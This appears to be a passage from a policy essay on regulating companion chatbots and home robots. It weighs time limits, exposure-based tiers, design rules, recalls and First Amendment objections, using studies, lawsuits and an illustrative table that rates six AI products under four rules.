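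A better defence of the time limits is that they protect time for sleep, homework and friends. A legislator can think five hours on a school night is too many without knowing how emotional dependence changes with use. Parents limit television for the same reason. But this argument applies equally to games and videos, so it doesn't explain why companion chatbots need a limit of their own.

The time of day also matters. Maria Raine testified that her son's last conversation with ChatGPT was at 4:30 in the morning. An early version of the bill would have stopped notifications at night and during school hours, and the final law turns them off by default at all hours. Neither version would stop a child who had time left from opening the app at 4:30 in the morning.

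TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that fixed hours would replace the risk assessment that the bill requires. Because the definition covers general-purpose assistants, TechNet argued, the limits have to suit a 17-year-old doing schoolwork as well as a child with a virtual friend. This objection seems right. Suppose a student spends two hours revising chemistry with an assistant that counts as a companion chatbot. If her parents haven't linked an account, she can't ask it another question until the next day, even though none of her use was emotional. The same time limit would apply to a student who spent those two hours in simulated friendship, although the feature rules distinguish between the two.

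The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) argued that even career researchers have reached no clear conclusions about the effects of technology use. The chamber and its allies made this argument against audits, but it applies at least as strongly to a numerical limit. Some children's advocates wanted stricter rules. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed an early version of the bill because it did not ban chatbots from manipulating children into coming back. The final law's rules on romance, special relationships and emotional reliance partly meet that objection.

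A time rule can also depend on what the user says. Another California bill of 2026, AB 1988, proposed a 20-minute pause if a user repeated or escalated a credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. The length of the pause is still a guess, but the rule would apply to someone in danger in the first ten minutes of a conversation without interrupting a student studying chemistry.

### Evidence from China's limits on gaming

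The best evidence on whether legal time limits change behaviour comes from video games. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. In *No Evidence that Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the rule and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. After the rule took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to be played heavily in any given week.

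The study's records did not show players' ages, so a fall among children could have been hidden by the much larger number of adults. The data also covered only one part of the industry, and some games may not have enforced the rule. The result shows that enacting a limit is not enough to produce a visible change, but it doesn't prove that limits fail when companies apply them.

China tightened the rule in 2021 to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, or three hours in an ordinary week. In 2022 an industry body, the China Game Industry Group Committee, reported that more than 75% of young players spent less than three hours a week on games. That suggests much wider compliance, but the industry had a strong interest in reporting success, and the figures may miss children who play on a grandparent's account.

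California's limits will probably be harder to enforce than China's. China requires video game players to register with a real name and ID number, and children still get around this by using an adult's. California will rely largely on an age that a parent enters when setting up a phone.

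## The argument for exposure tiers, tested premise by premise

California's limit of two hours a day has little evidence behind it, but an exposure tier doesn't have to limit anyone's hours. A law could instead use exposure to decide which companies must test their products for longer, report on them or redesign them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some serious harms from companion and embodied AI grow with closeness, duration and privacy of use.
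2. A model's capability does not track those harms.
3. Regulators can know a product's exposure well enough to set duties by it.
4. Duties set this way prevent more harm for their cost than other rules would.

Nobody seems to have defended all four premises together, although Ning and Ding, BEUC and others accept parts of the argument. The argument needs all four. If capability tracked the harms, for example, lawmakers could keep their present tiers and lower the thresholds.

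### Whether harm grows with exposure

The first premise is easiest to defend for robots. Someone who sleeps within reach of a humanoid every night is more likely to be there when it falls than someone who passes it once a week. The trials only partly support the premise for companions. Weeks of personal conversation increased attachment, but attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and no trial has tested whether it matters that the user is alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue, but notes that systematic studies are lacking.

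People also respond differently to the same exposure. Besides the 23% of participants with the dependency profile, Kirk and colleagues found that 45% came to like the AI more and miss it more, 18% came to feel less of both, and 14% liked it more without missing it more. All four groups had the same schedule of short weekday chats, so a tier based on hours would have treated them alike.

The topic of conversation mattered too. After a month of discussing politics with the AI, people were in better emotional health than those who had talked to it only once, while people who had discussed personal matters were not. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations may have deprived people of a benefit rather than harmed them directly, but this is tentative because the comparison was not randomized.

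These differences don't defeat the premise, because a tier needs only a rough ranking. Products in the upper tier must do more harm on average than those in the lower one, but harm doesn't have to rise in a straight line with exposure. The curve that Kirk and colleagues found was also for the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour, with attachment highest at a moderate setting. This is evidence against a rule that treats a warmer model as always worse, but much weaker evidence against a rule based on weeks of use.

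Differences between people are a bigger problem for limits on users than for duties on providers. A cap on hours restricts every user to protect perhaps a quarter of them. Requiring providers to look for users in trouble avoids that restriction, and it makes more sense for an app whose customers return every night than for one they open once a month.

### Whether a more capable model does more in less time

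A more capable model might remember better, argue better and read a user's mood more accurately. It could then have more effect per minute, so an exposure tier that ignored capability would underrate it. In the simplest case,

total effect = effect per minute × minutes of use.

If one person talks to a small companion model for 60 minutes a night and another talks to a frontier assistant for 20, the assistant would need three times the effect per minute to match the companion. Nobody knows whether its effect is that strong. Kirk and colleagues describe the model in their trial as several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems. The formula also treats time and strength as interchangeable, which is doubtful for attachment.

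Companies have better data on what keeps people talking. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared models on the app of Chai Research, a companion company, by giving each to a separate group of users for 30 days. Each of three small models, with 6 or 13 billion parameters, held users' attention less well than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion. That supports the objection. But when the app drew each reply at random from one of the three small models, users were more engaged than with GPT-3.5, and the mixture took about a twentieth of the computation to run.

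Meta got a similar result by repeated tuning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of Llama 3.1 to make its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. One tool predicted whether a user would send another message within ten minutes, and the team used its predictions to choose examples for further training. In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of eight new versions increased engagement. The best raised the company's measure of engagement depth by 19.4%.

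Engagement is not the same as harm, and Chai had a commercial reason to show that cheap models are good enough. Still, both results suggest that a developer can increase exposure considerably without training a much larger model. A compute threshold would probably miss that increase, while an exposure tier would detect it from usage figures. The tier would also count any extra hours that a more capable model attracts, but it would miss any increase in the model's effect per minute of use.

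The premise needs narrowing for robots. A heavier, stronger humanoid can do more damage, so some of its capabilities clearly do track harm, but training compute doesn't measure weight or motor force. The defensible version is that compute and general test scores are poor guides to these harms, and that the law still needs to rate what a product can do to the person in front of it.

### Whether regulators can know exposure in time

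Before a product is released, its developer has no usage logs and can only forecast exposure. Forecasts are least reliable for general-purpose assistants, because people decide what to use them for. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their UK participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT (68%), and very few had used a dedicated companion (5%). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people sometimes form relationships by accident with systems they were using for work.

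Simulation might help before launch. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 432 relationships between simulated users aged 3 to 29 and six language models, each lasting 30 simulated days. They scored the model's safety each day from 0 to 4 and tracked the share of relationships whose average score so far was at least as good as the first day's. By day 30 that share had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model, with little change after about day 20. They conclude that short tests overstate safety, above all for adolescents.

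The fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The share starts at 100% by definition. If scores only varied at random from day to day, the first day's score would beat the long-run average about half the time, so the share would fall to roughly half and level off without any real decline in safety. This kind of simulation also predicts only how a model will behave in a long relationship and doesn't estimate how many people will have one.

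Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, replies that data is not hard to get after launch. Companies already record how people use their chatbots, for advertising and training, so lawmakers only have to decide whether companies must share those records. This is a good answer for hours and days of use, but not for privacy of use, which providers can't measure without intruding further. A workable tier would have to infer privacy from the type of product, so the third premise is true for hours and days but doubtful for privacy.

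### Whether the benefits justify the cost

Benefits can also grow with use. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out that the better a general-purpose model relieves loneliness and gives advice that seems good, the more people come to rely on it. Long hours of use could therefore come from an app that traps its users or from one that helps them, and most likely come from one that does some of both.

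The trial by Kirk and colleagues allows a rough estimate of what one duty might achieve. With one extra case of the dependency profile per 23 users of a relationship-seeking model, a law that moved 2,300 users to a relationship-avoiding one would mean that about

2,300 / 23 = 100

fewer people would show the profile within a month. All 2,300 would have a chatbot that people rated about 7 points less engaging on a 100-point scale, though no less helpful. Whether that is a good bargain depends on whether the dependency profile does people any harm.

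The calculation also concerns a design change, whereas an exposure tier would only decide which companies had to make it. Nobody has compared the costs and benefits of applying the rule by exposure with those of applying it to every companion, so the fourth premise has the least evidence behind it.

Limiting exposure also restricts the autonomy of adults. A man who fully understands that his companion is an AI may prefer an evening with it to an evening alone, and a cap would take that choice from him to protect people who cope less well. Duties on providers interfere less, but a law requiring a colder model would still prevent him from buying the warm one he liked. Informing users, monitoring for signs of trouble and making it easy to leave would protect others without removing what he values.

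### The free-speech objection

Exposure tiers also face a constitutional problem in the United States. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI output because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and shape guardrails. On this view, a rule that stopped an adult's conversation with an AI after two hours would raise the same problem as a rule that stopped him from finishing a novel.

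FIRE, a free-speech group, compares state chatbot bills with social media laws that courts have blocked. Its examples include a New York bill that would have made companies shut down certain companions for 24 hours whenever a user expressed possible thoughts of self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a comparison with a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children.

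Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. In the lawsuit over 14-year-old Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that she still allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech.

The closest test of a time limit concerns California's social media law SB 976, which caps a minor's default feed at one hour a day and bars personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Judge Edward Davila refused to block key parts of the law in August 2026, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). He accepted that a platform expresses a view when it bans content about self-harm, but held that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of what users already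 seem to want. EPIC had argued for much the same distinction in a brief. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the ruling for protecting a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it.

Davila's reasoning only partly applies to companions. A feed ranks other people's posts, whereas a companion itself produces the words the user came for. The ruling also concerns minors, so it would be little help to a government that capped adults' hours.

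Duties to test products and report usage are legally safer than caps because they don't restrict the conversation. Rules against particular features fall in between. Bernstein argues that features which induce attachment are functional rather than expressive, and expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows a rule that serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. A court might agree that push notifications are functional but still treat a companion's "Please don't go" as speech.

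### Leaving companions to capability tiers and the courts

A defender of capability tiers could accept that companions hurt some people and still oppose a new tier for them. On this view, AI-specific law would deal with catastrophes, and courts would treat companions like any other defective product. Liability can be demanding; in *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* (Issues in Science and Technology), J. B. Branch suggests insurance and liability requirements like those US law imposes on oil shippers.

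Liability requires no tiers and no routine usage reports. It also lets judges look at what happened to one person instead of guessing about a whole class of products. But it mostly works after someone is harmed, and a family has to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Branch concedes that emotional harm is harder to track than oil in water.

### Rules on design features

Design rules have better experimental support than exposure tiers, because researchers have randomly varied a model's warmth but not the hours people spend with it each day. A regulator can also test a feature before launch without collecting data from users.

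In a recent article, *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (Issues in Science and Technology), Jonathan Zittrain and a Harvard colleague suggest that minors should choose the chatbot's role, such as tutor or companion, at the start of each conversation, and that the chatbot should have to keep to it. Each role would carry its own duties, and providers could disable the companion role below a certain age. Zittrain and his colleague compare this with banking, where a savings account can't quietly turn into an account for trading with borrowed money. They also warn that blocking young people's access entirely would itself harm them, because they need to become fluent with AI.

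This would prevent the gradual shift from homework help to confiding that exposure rules are meant to catch. It would be awkward, though, if a 14-year-old chose the tutor and then started crying about her parents' divorce. The tutor would arguably be leaving its role if it comforted her, but going back to fractions would fail her.

Design rules also depend on definitions that companies try to influence. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies want chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. An exposure law could contain exemptions too, but published usage figures would at least show how much use was exempt.

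### Proof of safety and recall

Bernstein proposes the most demanding alternative, which treats companions as a public health problem. Bernstein's brief describes three layers of harm: missing safeguards, designs that manipulate people into attachment, and damage to social skills. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product stays within its safeguards, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. American regulators now treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. Bernstein would have them consider the software's effect on health instead.

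Many companions are already on sale, so Bernstein considers recall the most urgent power. A regulator could order an unsafe companion off the market until its maker fixed it, often through a remote software update, as already happens with some cars. Bernstein expects regulators would seldom need to give the order, because carmakers and device makers start most recalls themselves when they know an agency could force them. On this account, the proposed bans on companions for minors amount to recalls, since a company could return with a safer design. If a foreign company ignored the rules, the government could require Apple and Google to remove its app from their American stores.

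Bernstein wants all companies to meet the same minimum safety standard, because a company that makes its companion less engaging will lose customers to rivals that don't. Exposure tiers don't address this problem, and they might even worsen it by giving lighter duties to a new, manipulative app that few people use yet.

Bernstein and a supporter of exposure tiers would disagree most about what to do while the evidence is uncertain. If nobody knows whether a companion displaces friendships, Bernstein's rule would keep it off the market, while an exposure tier would let it launch with duties that increase as people use it more. The stricter approach is easier to justify for a toy aimed at five-year-olds than for an app that adults choose.

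Proving safety could also take a long time. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) puts the usual path to market at about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices. AI companies replace their models far more often than that. A trial long enough to rule out harm to children's friendships would have to give the companion to some children before anyone knew it was safe.

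Recalls are harder on companion users than on drivers, because an update that removes a companion's affection may feel like losing a friend, while a brake repair leaves the rest of the car as it was. Bernstein acknowledges that such changes have distressed adult users and concludes that regulators should act before more people become attached. The brief does not cover therapy or elder care, where a sudden recall might do the most damage.

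### Six systems under four rules

Sorting the same products under different rules shows where each rule goes wrong. The illustrative ratings below rest on assumptions about a typical active user, and another assessor could reasonably rate several products differently.

The first rule is a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The coding agent and the general-purpose assistant run on models above it. The talking toy's maker rents the assistant's model over the internet, and the other three products run on small models. The second rule is the EU AI Act as amended in 2026.

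The third rule uses exposure alone and gives a product one point for each of the following:

- closeness, if people regularly touch it or confide in it;
- duration, if they spend at least 30 minutes with it on 15 or more days a month;
- privacy, if they are usually alone with it.

Three points put a product in the high tier, two in the middle tier, and one or none in the low tier.

The fourth rule borrows the sum behind the machinery standard's risk graph:

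level = 1 + 2s + f + p.

The term s is 1 if a serious failure would usually kill or permanently injure someone, including a bystander. The exposure term f is 1 if the product scores for both closeness and duration. The term p is 1 if the person at risk could hardly see the harm coming or escape it. Being alone counts towards p. Levels 1 to 5 correspond to a to e, and e is the strictest.

| System | Closeness | Duration | Privacy | Severity (s) | Hard to avoid (p) |
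|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app on a small model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Frontier coding agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Home humanoid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Care robot for a person with dementia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Talking toy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, the care robot's level is 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5, or e. The four rules then give these results.

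| System | Compute threshold | EU AI Act | Exposure alone | Severity, exposure and avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Below | Usually disclosure only | High | c |
| Coding agent | Above | Systemic-risk duties for its model | Low | d |
| Home humanoid | Below | Its people-detecting vision may be high-risk from August 2028 | Middle | d |
| Care robot | Below | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside inspection; otherwise like the humanoid | High | e |
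| Assistant with memory | Above | Systemic-risk duties for its model, disclosure for the product | Low | a |
| Talking toy | Model above, with duties on the model's developer and none on the toy maker | High-risk from August 2028 if its chatbot is a safety component and it needs outside assessment | Middle | c |

Compute thresholds could miss the dangerous capabilities their supporters want to catch. A small model distilled from the coding agent could keep most of its hacking skill, cost criminals less to run and still fall below the threshold.

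The AI Act is meant to protect vulnerable people, but it can treat two identical care robots differently. If one company sells its robot to treat agitation in dementia and another sells the same machine as a household companion, only the first is likely to be a medical device, even though both would be used overnight beside someone who can't judge what they are.

Scoring by exposure alone gives a diary app, which isn't in the table, the same three points as the companion app. A teenager who writes in the diary alone for half an hour every night confides in it as much as she might in a companion, but it never replies. This result is absurd because the rule ignores what a product does with a user's trust. The rule also puts the coding agent in the low tier, which few people would defend after the UK tests in which frontier models broke into a simulated company network.

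The combined rule handles the diary and the coding agent better, but it places the companion app below the agent and the humanoid. Many supporters of exposure tiers would object, since companions are their main concern. The app's placement depends on treating the usual harm from a companion as reversible. A regulator persuaded by the lawsuits over users' deaths would set s to 1, which would move the app from c to e. The evidence doesn't settle which value of s is right, and no other rating in the formula matters as much.

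The assistant's result is also questionable. Suppose the assistant has 100 million users and 1% of them confide in it every night. Those million people may far outnumber the companion app's users, but the product gets the lightest level because its typical user asks about spreadsheets. If the regulator rated it by its heaviest users instead, it would join the companion app at level c, and the other 99 million people would be using a product regulated as a confidant. Here too, duties triggered by personal conversations would work better.

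The care robot gets the strictest level, which seems right for its risks but doesn't reflect its benefits. PARO, a robotic seal from Japan, eased anxiety and depression in people with dementia and often reduced their need for medication, according to a letter replying to Branch in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*. The letter also warns that these patients can't give informed consent to a machine they mistake for a living thing. Strict duties could protect them, or could lead a maker not to sell the robot at all.

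Every version of the combined rule depends on capability. The coding agent may endanger people who have never heard of it, and a regulator could give it a severity of 1 only after someone had tested how well it hacks.

### Revising a provisional tier

Forecasts of exposure are often wrong, so a law could make a product's first tier provisional, then raise or lower it based on usage reports. Branch wants a federal agency to presume that companions aimed at adolescents are high-risk, with independent audits before launch and monitoring afterwards. Similarly, the machinery standard requires a designer without data to assume high exposure.

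Suppose any product that can sustain a relationship starts in the middle tier. Every three months, its provider reports how many active accounts were in heavy use, meaning at least an hour a day on 15 or more days a month. The product is reviewed if heavy accounts exceed either 5% of active accounts or 50,000. It can move down only after a full year below both thresholds without a serious incident. These numbers are placeholders, and a regulator would have to justify the actual ones.

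A companion app with 200,000 active accounts, 12,000 of them in heavy use, would exceed the percentage:

12,000 / 200,000 = 6%.

It would go up for review even if the average user spent only 12 minutes a day. An assistant with 100 million accounts, a million of them heavy users, would be at 1%, well below the percentage threshold but far above the absolute one. Without the absolute threshold, a provider could escape review by attracting enough casual users.

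Heavy use should prompt a closer look but not decide the tier by itself, because some of the assistant's heaviest users will be programmers at work. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that regulators distinguish between emotionally meaningful use, signs of escalating reliance, and visible harm. They would also assess each behaviour, such as dependence or withdrawal from other people, on its own instead of combining them into one score. Automated detectors could flag conversations, but people would have to interpret them.

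The reviewers could then match the duty to the problem. If users kept handing their decisions to the chatbot, the provider might have to make it ask for their own view before giving advice. If the main problem was users withdrawing from friends, the chatbot could point them to other sources of support and stop presenting itself as the only one.

Companies would have reasons to manipulate the figures. A provider near the threshold could split its app in two, so the law should combine the figures for all the companions one company runs. A provider could also lock out its heaviest users just before the quarterly count, which would hurt the people the tier exists to protect. Counting closed accounts as heavy users for the rest of the year would remove most of the incentive to do this.

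Provisional tiers suit emotional risks better than physical ones. A humanoid robot has to meet its force limits from the first day, because a single fall could kill someone. Regulators would have reason to add duties if usage data later showed that families let it work around sleeping children, but a year without accidents would not justify loosening the force limits.
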